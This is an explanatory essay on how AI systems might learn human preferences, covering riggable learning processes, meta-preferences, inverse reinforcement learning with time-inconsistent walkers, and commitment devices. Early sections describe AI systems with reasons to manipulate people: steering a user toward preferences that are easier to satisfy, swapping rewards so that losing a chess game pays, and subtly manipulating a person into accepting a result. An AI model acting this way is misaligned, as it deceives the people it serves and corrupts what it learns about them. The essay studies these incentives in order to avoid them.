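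Now suppose each parent's answer is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. The child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask, because either parent will recommend it with probability one half. The paper calls such a process unriggable, meaning that the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. But the child can still influence the result. In the world where his mother would say banker and his father would say doctor, the right career depends on which parent he asks, and neither career is right until he does.

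If he knows in advance that his mother will say banker and his father will say doctor, he can choose his career by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. The two philosophers are like these parents because the scheduler already knows what each will advise and that the woman will accept it. Her answer after the meeting therefore contains no new information about her.

A riggable process also gives a system a reason to steer which preference it learns. Suppose the child loses 5 points if he asks his mother, whichever career he ends up with. Scored as a banker, he gets 5 if he asks his mother and 10 if he asks his father. Scored as a doctor, he gets −4 and 1. Asking his father is better on both scales, but he will still ask his mother, because that makes him a banker with 5 points instead of a doctor with 1. Similarly, an assistant judged on how well it satisfies the woman's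 settled preference would have a reason to send her to Long, since letting someone die at a hundred is presumably easier than keeping her alive forever. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces this kind of manipulation to a conflict between following one's current values and learning one's future ones, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

The scheduler could toss a coin to choose the philosopher. This would favour neither side, but the woman's view about her own death would depend on the coin. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can have reason to manipulate even an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function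 still has a probability of one half, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

The paper offers a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Applying it to the woman would still require some fact about her that doesn't depend on the meeting, and it is not obvious what that fact would be.

### Going up a level

One commenter suggests looking for the answer in a still higher preference. When their own values are inconsistent, this commenter tries to resolve the conflict with a further moral judgement, and the woman might do the same. Another participant doubts that most people have preferences beyond about two levels. This participant says that people whose values clash often go by feeling and social factors, as when someone who thinks that markets solve everything has to think about global warming. The reply is that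 anyone can keep asking "why?" and go back through dozens of layers. The sceptic accepts this, but meant articulated meta-preferences that explain the preferences below them.

Asking "why?" produces reasons and causes, which need not rank one preference above another. The woman may know why she doesn't want to live past a hundred and why she wants to see next spring, and still have no view about which preference should prevail. The commenter who defends the many layers reports finding no further "why" behind only one thing, the will to live. If the woman's reasons also ended there, going up through the levels would bring her back to the wish for another year, which is one of the two preferences in conflict.

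Her third-order preferences are also likely to be less formed than her second-order ones. Few forty-year-olds have considered whether to trust Long's way of settling such questions or Kurtz's, so a scheduler could influence her answer at least as easily. Going up a level works if she already holds some relevant principle, such as keeping the promises she makes to herself, but it doesn't give her one.

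The first commenter also proposes showing the woman that her answer depends on which philosopher she meets first. This seems more promising because it gives her something new to judge, and she might reasonably decide to discount both philosophers. At the least, she would know that someone was choosing for her. But in Armstrong's example she never changes her mind after the first meeting, so the system has to tell her beforehand, based on a prediction. The commenter admits that the proposal relies on simulating people accurately and is nowhere near a general solution. Ten arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 orders, too many to show her, and whoever selects which ones she sees could influence her answer, just as the scheduler of the meetings could.

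### One-step hypotheticals

Armstrong himself limits the influence by keeping the questions short. *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the fact that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, though a question can quickly bring up others. Armstrong defines a hypothetical as a brief event that leads a person to picture a situation and judge it, such as a friend's question, an email, or something on a television in the background. The person need not reply. The event also has to be the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones have not already changed her. A one-step hypothetical may raise a problem that is new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe.

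A system can ask only one question first, so it has to estimate how the person would react to each question if it were the only one asked.

This rules out both Long and Kurtz, because they argue with her at length. Instead, the system would estimate her immediate reactions to many short questions. Armstrong expects these reactions to contradict each other, more often when the question is unfamiliar. Suppose the woman would side with the long term on 80% of questions that mention the shape of a whole life, but on only 20% of those that mention her next birthday. She then favours the long term half the time if the system considers equal numbers of each, and 65% of the time if it considers three times as many about a whole life. Whoever compiles the questions therefore still has considerable control over the answer.

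Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone at different times, and in different words, what they would pay for a small violin. The average is about 5.5, but the answers vary with the time of day and with whether the questioner mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. A system could give the evening answers extra weight because there are fewer of them. It could also try to work out which of the morning, midday and evening selves is the real one, or whether the person truly cares about handmade things or just likes the word. Armstrong says the person's meta-preferences would be highly relevant to these choices. Using meta-preferences this way helps with pricing the violin, but it is circular in the woman's case, because her meta-preference is what the system is trying to find.

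In practice, he adds, a system could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted further answers. It would have to learn general patterns by observing the person elsewhere and use them to correct a single answer. A commenter asks whether the later answers are the tainted ones, since people usually expect their opinions to improve with thought. This is a serious objection in the woman's case, because her first reaction to the idea of living past a hundred may be worth much less than her view after a month's thought. A rule that protects her from being talked into something by Long also prevents her from learning anything from him.

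Another commenter asks whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, which they then rationalise and stick to. Armstrong answers that they do a bit of both, but that the answers would not be completely random and would contain a lot of information. He isn't worried about the later rationalising, because the system never actually asks most of the questions. However, if the woman would have made up her answer on the spot, an accurate estimate of it may show how she improvises, but a designer needs a further argument for letting that estimate decide when she dies.

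### Futures the system has not influenced

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* allows for longer reflection by averaging over future weights, leaving out futures that the system has unduly influenced. Armstrong shows why this is needed by offering his bacon lover liposuction, an option the man has hardly thought about. He will be against it if the description he hears begins "lazy people can cheat by", but in favour if it begins "efficient people can optimise by".

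To apply this to the woman, a system would have to estimate what she would have come to think if it had not arranged her diary. If she would have met Long first in seven out of ten of those futures, the long term might get a weight of 0.7. The weight would then depend on chance and on everyone else who might have influenced her, rather than on the system. Relatives and advertisers have motives too, and it isn't clear why views they gave her would be more her own than views the system gave her. Armstrong says that the exact definition of the permitted futures is vitally important and still has to be established.

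The average may also fit none of the futures. In an example from the same post, a value will have a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, so the system sets it to 5. Whichever weight the person ends up with, the system will be using one they don't share. If the person also wants to agree with the system about their values, the system has a reason to push them towards 5. The woman would be wholehearted about dying at a hundred after meeting Long, and equally wholehearted about living on after meeting Kurtz, so a weight halfway between would not describe her in either case.

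### Meta-preferences with conditions

Perhaps her meta-preference is better formed than it looks but is conditional. Armstrong generally thinks of meta-preferences this way in *Conditional meta-preferences*. People may want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disasters. Someone may even want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it if most of their social group does.

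The woman might want to follow whichever philosopher convinces her. Her preferences would then be consistent, and the meeting would only supply a missing fact. The discussion under *Humans are not agents* similarly describes her as having a mix of the two preferences that depends on whom she meets first. But this description gives the scheduler no reason to arrange one meeting instead of the other, because either would satisfy the condition.

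In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong accepts a conditional meta-preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, can meet its condition. Otherwise, a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would let in all the persuasion that one-step hypotheticals keep out. He adds that this wish might cancel itself out, since many different theories can sound convincing. The woman's case is an example, because whichever philosopher she met first would convince her.

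It would help her to set a more careful condition, such as being guided only by arguments that would have persuaded her in whatever order she heard them. Neither Long's arguments nor Kurtz's meet this condition, so the system would disregard her conversations with both. It would still need a default to decide whether she gets another year.

The condition can also concern the system, as when people reject any account of their values that a machine produces. In *Resolving human values*, Armstrong suggests that if someone would object equally to every answer, the system may as well ignore the objection, since it doesn't favour any answer. If the objection would be weaker in some circumstances, the system can try to reduce it and trade it off against other values. In the 2019 agenda, he notes that people may be objecting to how the result was imposed on them, and he passes on a suggestion to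 involve them in constructing it. He also wonders whether a system might subtly manipulate a person into accepting the result, provided its designers were confident it was safe.

A commenter asks why the system shouldn't just let people change the result, and warns that they would trust it less if they found out it had manipulated them. A further problem is that if a system could manipulate the woman into accepting its answer, it could probably have got her to accept the opposite answer too, so her acceptance would not be evidence that it had understood her.

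### Which moment counts

Even a fully formed meta-preference can change over time. At forty, the woman may sincerely want her plan to prevail, and at a hundred she may just as sincerely want it not to. Armstrong's agenda constructs a person's utility function at a given time, and allows averaging over some period around it. If the period is short, the result fits momentary urges too closely, but lengthening it leaves more room for manipulation and drift. Averaging over a week or a year around her fortieth birthday would reduce the effect of a bad mood, but would not include anything she thinks at a hundred.

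One source of drift is that people act on their meta-preferences. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner points out that someone who changes their preferences, for example by developing empathy, will probably also change their meta-preferences, and therefore how they change themselves next. He compares this to water flowing downhill. It may stop at a nearby lake, where the person is still recognisable and perhaps a little more consistent, or run out to the ocean, where many different people would end up alike. Steiner isn't sure the comparison is right, because people can also change in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to say how far they have gone. The woman's meeting with Long or Kurtz would be a jump of this kind.

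The obvious moments to choose are the present and the time when she will live with the result. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that both have serious drawbacks. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, and would acquire a banker's values in the process. On a scale from 0 to 1, he now rates his life as an artist at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

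A system that judges each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it will favour making him a banker, since that life scores 1 and his life as an artist scores 0.8, even though he now objects. Like the child who asks his mother, it would choose the goal that is easier to satisfy. A system that uses only his present preferences will leave him as he is. But if he became a banker anyway, that system would count turning him back into an artist as an improvement, however content he was.

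Voorhoeve also considers weighting each set of preferences by how long Paul holds it. If Paul has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would improve his welfare even if he saw no value in them. The woman would fare much worse, because if each year of her life from twenty to ninety-nine counted equally, eighty years of preferring to die at a hundred would outweigh what she wanted on the morning of her birthday.

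These difficulties don't arise every time someone changes their mind. Long and Kurtz are a problem because they change the standard by which lives are ranked. Voorhoeve's contrasting case is a hedonist who always ranks lives by how much pleasure they give her. She plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but when the day comes she prefers steak. Her standard hasn't changed, and it favors the steak. If the woman of forty had a constant standard like this, a system could use it to decide between her plan and her wish for another year.

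Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced Paul or subverted his reasoning, because either might discredit what he thinks afterwards. A similar doubt applies to feedback from users whom an assistant has already changed.

Some people try to settle the matter in advance. In Parfit's 1984 example, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, which he does in middle age.

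Unlike the woman of forty, the young Russian has a definite view about which of his selves should prevail. But so does the older man, and the young man's confidence doesn't show that he is entitled to decide for both. The young man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. This gives her a reason to keep her promise to him, but it also makes the land look more like the older man's property, which weakens the young man's claim to give it away.

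Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares the Russian to Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. Fernando would like to sign up, which is irreversible, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew combines the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average, rather than choosing a single moment, and devotes the second part of the book to setting the weights.

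Suppose that the woman at forty assigns a value of 10 to dying at a hundred, that her later self assigns 6 to living another year, and that each assigns 0 to the alternative. With equal weights, dying at a hundred gets 5 and another year gets 3. If the present self has a weight of 0.3 and the later self 0.7, the totals are 3 and 4.2, so she should have the year. The result changes at a present-self weight of 0.375, so two designers who chose 0.35 and 0.4 would make opposite decisions about her life. The scale matters too, as it did for bacon and slimness. If a designer assigned 1 to each self's preferred outcome, the result would change at 0.5 instead.

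The weights may also have to change as she gets older. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Most people would probably tell her to go to university, giving her old ambition little or no weight. But by the woman's hundredth birthday, the plan she made at forty is also an old ambition. If the wishes of past selves count for little, a system that would have favored her plan at forty will reject it when it is time to carry it out.

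Giang, also from Pettigrew's book, is much easier to help. He values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and he is sure that spending more time with his friend Gail would help him do so. Someone arranging his diary could schedule more visits to Gail and so follow a meta-preference he already has. The woman has given her scheduler no such meta-preference to follow.

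A cautious designer might try to avoid choosing weights for her by having the assistant grant her another year and ask again on her next birthday. Death is irreversible and another year is not, which is a good reason for an uncertain system to wait. Waiting seems right on any one birthday, but the same reasoning applies every year. If the assistant always follows it, she will live forever, just as if the scheduler had sent her to Kurtz.

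## The walker and the doughnut shop: inferring the long-term preference from behaviour

Asking the woman whether her plan or her wish for another year should prevail could create a preference she did not already have. A system might instead infer what people want from what they do, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. The usual version assumes that people pursue their goals about as well as they can, apart from random slips. Someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop does not fit this description. A system that relied on the assumption might predict her next cigarette accurately and still conclude that she values smoking more than quitting.

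In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use the example of a similar smoker to introduce an early remedy. They give the system a model of two systematic errors, false beliefs and time inconsistency, and have it infer a person's preferences and errors together.

### Alice and Beth

Their main example is a walker looking for lunch on a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start, while D2 is on the shortest route to the café. Alice sets out along that route, turns off at D2 and eats doughnuts. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to D1, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2.

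Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting, a smoother relative of the present bias described earlier. They multiply the value of anything d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k controls how steeply value falls with delay. Alice and Beth can have the same tastes and the same k. They differ in how they predict their own later choices. Alice is a naive planner, who assumes that she will go on ranking the restaurants as she does now. Beth is a sophisticated planner, who correctly predicts that her ranking will change as she gets closer to a doughnut.

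Some invented distances and utilities show how this works. Let a doughnut be worth 10, lunch at the café 24, and k be 1.

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at start | Value one step before D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4 | 2.0 | |
| D2 | 5 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Café, direct route | 8 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Café, detour | 10 | 2.2 | |

At the start, the café by the direct route looks best to Alice, so she heads for it. One step before D2, the doughnut is worth 5.0 to her and the café 4.8, so she turns off to D2. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so for her the direct route leads to D2 and is worth only 1.7. She takes the detour, which is worth 2.2. If someone closed the detour, she would give up on the café and go to D1. If the café were worth 30, its value near D2 would be 6.0, and she could walk past the shop without turning off.

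Beth seems to have a meta-preference about which of her preferences should take priority, but the model doesn't include one. She takes the detour because, at the start, she values it more than D1.

### From a walk to a preference

A system infers preferences by reversing this reasoning. Alice's walk shows that she preferred the café to D1 at the start, so the café must be worth more than 18. She chose the doughnut when she was near D2, so the café must be worth less than 25. Beth's detour shows that the café is worth between 22 and 25. An observer who only recorded where they ate would conclude that the two women had opposite tastes.

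These ranges depend on k. If k were 0.5, Alice's walk would imply a utility for the café between about 16.7 and 20. The system therefore has to estimate k along with the utilities. It also has to allow for random slips, so Evans and colleagues make the probability of each action proportional to e^(α × value). When α is 0, the walker chooses at random, and as α grows, she chooses the best option more reliably. Near D2, with values of 5.0 and 4.8, she would pick the doughnut 55% of the time with α at 1 and 88% of the time with α at 10.

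A complete hypothesis about a walker specifies her utilities, her beliefs about which shops are open, k, α, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. The system starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | walk) ∝ P(walk | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The likelihoods below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and all the explanations have equal priors. In the third column, the two branches sell identical doughnuts. In the last column, the walker may like one branch better.

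| Explanation of Alice's walk | Likelihood of the walk | Posterior, identical branches | Posterior, branches may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts, slipped at random | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Prefers the café, slipped at random | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Prefers the café, naive | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Prefers the café, sophisticated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Prefers D2's doughnuts to D1's | 0.60 | | 0.60 |

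Temptation looks like a good explanation only when the list of explanations leaves out a better one. Even a naive walker takes this route only if the café is worth somewhat more to her than a doughnut, but not too much more, so temptation gives the route only a modest likelihood.

### What human judges made of the walks

Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting that she preferred the café. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations, taken from those people had written in a pilot study, on a scale from 1 to 3. The judges rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the most plausible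 for Beth's. Explanations based on a wish for variety, a liking for long walks or a simple preference for doughnuts received lower ratings. However, the judges had already learned from the earlier episodes which restaurant the walker preferred, so they mainly had to explain why she had departed from her usual route.

In the second experiment, the judges saw a single walk, knew nothing about the walker's tastes, and could not assume that she knew which shops were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's, with the noodle shop now closed. Their explanations mostly did not involve temptation. Alice might not have known about D1, or might have liked D2 better, and Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model also ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. A household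 assistant on its first evening is in much the same position as these judges, so it has little reason to treat one odd choice as a lapse.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by Beth's detour. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of the human judges, 54% thought she preferred the café. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval (47% to 61%) includes an even split. It also compares the share of people who hold an opinion with one model's degree of confidence. The 0.59 depends on the prior, and it rises if the designer assumes that large random slips are less common.

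The experiments could not check the inference against the walker's real preferences, because she had none. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Other explanations of the same walk

The formal result that Franklin and colleagues cite shows why such a standard is hard to find. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all her biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

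Alice's walk therefore fits at least three strange accounts of her. She may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she did, with a reward of 1 for each step she took and 0 for any other step. She may be perfectly anti-rational, hate each of those steps, and always choose what she most dislikes. Or she may want nothing and walk that way regardless. Watching her longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation, and all three accounts still fit.

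Scientists usually choose the simplest of such rival accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. A program that describes Alice's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the strange accounts, so all three are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little extra code, so a sensible account in which Alice prefers the café and is naive is about as simple as one in which she prefers doughnuts and her planning is backwards.

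They also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify in detail how strong each human bias is and when it applies. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this conjecture. If a system can't even distinguish a person's preferences from their opposites by simplicity, it can't use simplicity to work out that it should help her reach the café.

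This ambiguity can lead to large losses. Suppose an assistant must send Alice to one of the restaurants and can't tell her preferences from their opposites. If it picks one, it may be completely wrong, and if it tosses a coin, it still expects to lose half the difference in value between them. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this using an earlier theorem, showing that whatever a system does, some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

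A more plausible rival to the anti-rational Alice is an Alice who likes doughnuts best, but to whom healthy food looks better from a distance than it does close up. Her plan to eat at the café was then the mistake, and she corrected it when she reached D2, taking the same walk. Evans and colleagues' model cannot infer this from any number of walks, because their list of possible planners doesn't include this one. They define her preference as her undiscounted utility, and so count the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. This is a reasonable assumption, but the designer has to make it before the walks can help to estimate how strong the temptation is.

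Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The human judges in the first experiment apparently shared the one about temptation. But judgements of irrationality vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

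A system could ask Alice whether she regards the doughnut as a lapse and, if she does, treat it as one on her authority. Her meta-preference would then supply the missing assumption, a more basic role than adjusting a weight. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a person's assessment of her own rationality also depends on her history and on how someone presents the question. Relying on Alice's assessment would bring back the difficulty that observing her behaviour was supposed to avoid.

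### Changing one's mind for a reason

A designer who accepts the assumption about temptation still needs a way to recognise temptation. The clearest sign seems to be that a person plans one thing and then chooses another. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when they could choose again on the day.

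Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reproduce these figures with people who have no time inconsistency at all. On the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full that they want something healthy, which then beats the unhealthy snack by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack wins by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, since

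0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

Suppose 38% of people don't know in advance how hungry they will be, and all of them plan to eat healthily. The rest do know, and 20% of them plan to eat healthily. The total share who plan to eat healthily is then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%. On the day, 20% do. About 30% of the group switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. Their preferences stay the same throughout, and they switch only because they have learned how hungry they are.

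Strack and Taubinsky prove that this is a general problem. When there are only two options, or when the options lie on a scale and each person has a favourite point on it, a pattern of choices rules out consistent preferences only if people always reverse their ranking of some pair. New information could explain why Alice sets out for the café every day but turns off at D2 on four days out of five. It could not explain her turning off every day, unless she kept misjudging what she would find. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this kind in which people always reverse their ranking.

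Estimates of present bias have the same weakness. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to divide a task equally between two days, but does only 45% of it on average on the first day. Standard assumptions about what the person learns between planning and starting give a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. Other plausible assumptions fit the same data exactly and give values from 0.15 to 8.17. A β of 8.17 would mean the person gives the future far too much weight. Strack and Taubinsky argue that adding data on whether people pay to commit themselves doesn't remove the ambiguity.

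An exception arises when people can put a price on their options. In the published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can then identify time inconsistency. The snack example shows why, if one unit of utility is worth £1 both in advance and on the day. A person who doesn't know how they will feel would pay 20 pence in advance to have the healthy snack. On the day, a fifth of people would pay £5 for it and the others would pay £1 for the unhealthy one, which still averages 20 pence in favour of the healthy snack. New information spreads the prices out but doesn't change their average, so a shift in the average towards the unhealthy snack would need another explanation.

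An assistant could ask for such prices, though few people would want to give one every evening. It usually couldn't tell from viewing or eating records alone whether a person had given in to temptation or had realised they were hungry.

### How far the method has come

Later research has done much to clarify the method's limits but less to overcome them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study naive and sophisticated planners, and add a resolute planner who keeps to her original plan. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits that follow give 30. With k = 1, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once a person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The resolute planner buys the membership and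 exercises, the naive planner buys it but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated planner doesn't buy it.

They prove that even unlimited data about a hyperbolic discounter can leave her rewards too uncertain to work out what she should do under a different discount function. Adding a second set of rewards to their gym example shows how this happens. Another woman might get 1 from owning a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. If both women are naive, they behave identically, including their random slips. Without discounting, the first woman should exercise, for a total of 13. The second should buy the membership and go home, because she likes having it and exercise brings her no later benefit. An observer who knew k exactly and knew that both women were naive still couldn't tell which of them to encourage to exercise.

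Economists have reached a similar conclusion about present bias. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove that for sophisticated people any values of β and δ will fit the observed choices, given a suitable utility function. Researchers can usually narrow the values down if they find something that changes future rewards without changing today's, but in practice they can estimate the product of β and δ from such data much more precisely than either factor. A system might therefore learn that someone discounts next week heavily without learning whether she is present-biased or consistently impatient. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals instead, but Strack and Taubinsky's results show that these must also be interpreted carefully.

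Another approach is to take a person's goals as known and infer only her biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) do this for drivers in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, inferring which hazards a driver tends to overlook. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world and then on simulated agents in real traffic scenes. They recovered minor biases, such as ignoring traffic cones, better than dangerous ones, such as ignoring parked cars. Assuming the goal is reasonable in driving, since hardly anyone wants to crash, but assuming Alice's goal would settle in advance whether she wanted the café.

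A designer could also learn a person's biases on tasks where her goal is known and then apply them to tasks where it isn't. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, notes that a 2019 study that learned biases and rewards in two separate steps met significant practical difficulties. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring values from other values as well as from actions. A system can infer that Alice values the café from her desire to stay healthy and her belief that vegetables help, without seeing her go there. But she may value the doughnut for its own sake, and knowing why she values each doesn't show how much weight each should get.

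People may also be unsure what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still discovering which films she enjoys. If a system knows only that her average mistake shrinks towards zero, it can learn which choice is best for her, but it is not guaranteed in general to learn how much better that choice is than the others. This is a serious gap for a system that has to weigh a woman's preference for another episode against her preference for sleep. With stronger assumptions about how the person learns and makes mistakes, the system can also learn how much better one choice is than another. But all these results require her mistakes to fade with experience, so they don't cover a naive planner, who may turn off at D2 for the rest of her life.

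The most recent of these papers, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), proves that an observer of actions alone can't distinguish some biased users from unbiased users in a different environment. Suppose two kinds of film please someone 80% and 60% of the time, but she registers only half of these successes. She will choose exactly like an unbiased person whom the films please 40% and 30% of the time. A system can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by intervening to arrange a run of failures. For a film service, this would mean recommending bad films on purpose. An unbiased person gives up on the disappointing option, but a biased person who was confident in it keeps choosing it. The evidence consists of proofs, simulations and a test with a small language model.

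An assistant could run the equivalent experiment with Alice by sending her past D2 on some days and keeping her several streets away on others, and in time it might estimate k quite well. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do at every distance and still cannot tell whether her mistake was to eat the doughnut or to plan on the café.

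## Gym contracts and phone limits: do people pay to bind themselves?

Alice could give the observer a better clue by paying someone to close the doughnut shop. This would be a commitment device, which restricts or penalises a person's own later choices. Someone who pays for one seems to side with her long-term preferences. Because she gives something up, her choice may also be better evidence of a meta-preference than a casual remark about putting the long term first.

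In principle, the price a person will pay for commitment could measure how much she wants to keep to her plan. The person in the earlier example, with β = 0.6, plans to wait for 15 but takes 10 when the day comes. If she foresees this, she should be willing to give up as much as 5 of the later reward to have the option of taking 10 removed. A person with no present bias should give up nothing, because she will wait anyway.

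But a purchase like this doesn't prove that she has a meta-preference, any more than Beth's detour round the doughnut shop did. People always make such purchases while they are planning. If healthy food merely looked better to Alice from a distance, she would still pay to close the shop when she set out, and might pay to reopen it once she was standing outside. A system can learn from demand for commitment which preference a person favours in advance, but it needs some other reason to give her earlier judgement more authority than her later one.

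### Savings accounts, phones and groceries

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, designed a savings account for a Philippine bank. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set as a goal, according to *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the project. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 (28.4%) opened one. In the survey, clients chose between hypothetical smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were more patient about future trade-offs than about current ones were more likely to open the account, as the theory of present bias predicts.

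People can also use a locked account to protect savings from others. IPA reports that when the bank offered the account to married women with little bargaining power at home, they spent more on sewing machines, kitchen appliances and similar goods. Some of them may have wanted to protect the money from their husbands rather than from their later selves. A system that took every locked account as evidence that the client favors long-term preferences would misunderstand these women.

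In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report a randomised experiment in which letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less also kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. To separate habit from lack of self-control, the researchers fitted a model that includes both, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

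In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) give the share as about a third and recommend that policymakers consider ways to help users act on their long-run preferences. The figure is useful to a value learner because it measures how much of a behaviour people would give up. But it counts any use beyond what a person planned as a problem. It is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular woman's last half hour online was a lapse.

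A commitment device helps most if the people who take it up are the ones who would otherwise abandon their plans. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, tested this through two home grocery delivery programmes in food deserts (areas with little access to fresh food). *Sadoff, Samek, and Sprenger (2015) on Food* (2016), a blog outline of an early version, describes one programme. More than 200 customers received $10 a week for two weeks to spend on ten items from a list of ten healthy and ten unhealthy foods. They ordered in advance, could change their order later, and did not know they were in an experiment.

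Many customers did change their orders. When Sadoff and colleagues offered to make the advance choice binding, around half accepted, but those who had changed their orders were less likely to accept than those who had kept them. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with larger self-control problems are less aware of them. Strack and Taubinsky's results with hungry and full snackers suggest another explanation, that some customers change their orders for good reasons and want to remain free to do so. Under either explanation, a system that favoured the long term only for people who asked it to would mostly help people who already kept to their plans.

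Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, found something similar in 3,666 choices of dishes at a college canteen. People who were already exercising self-control took up a commitment device as soon as it was available, while those who declined it were present-biased. People's inconsistencies about food were unrelated to their inconsistencies about money, so an assistant that learned how someone saves could not assume that she wants the same help choosing food.

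### Temptations that people resist

A person may want a restriction even if she never gives in to temptation. *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (Toussaert, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the temptation was to read a story during a tedious task. Participants first ranked menus, some of which gave access to the story. A random mechanism then decided which menu each person got, so Toussaert could observe people facing the temptation after they had asked to avoid it.

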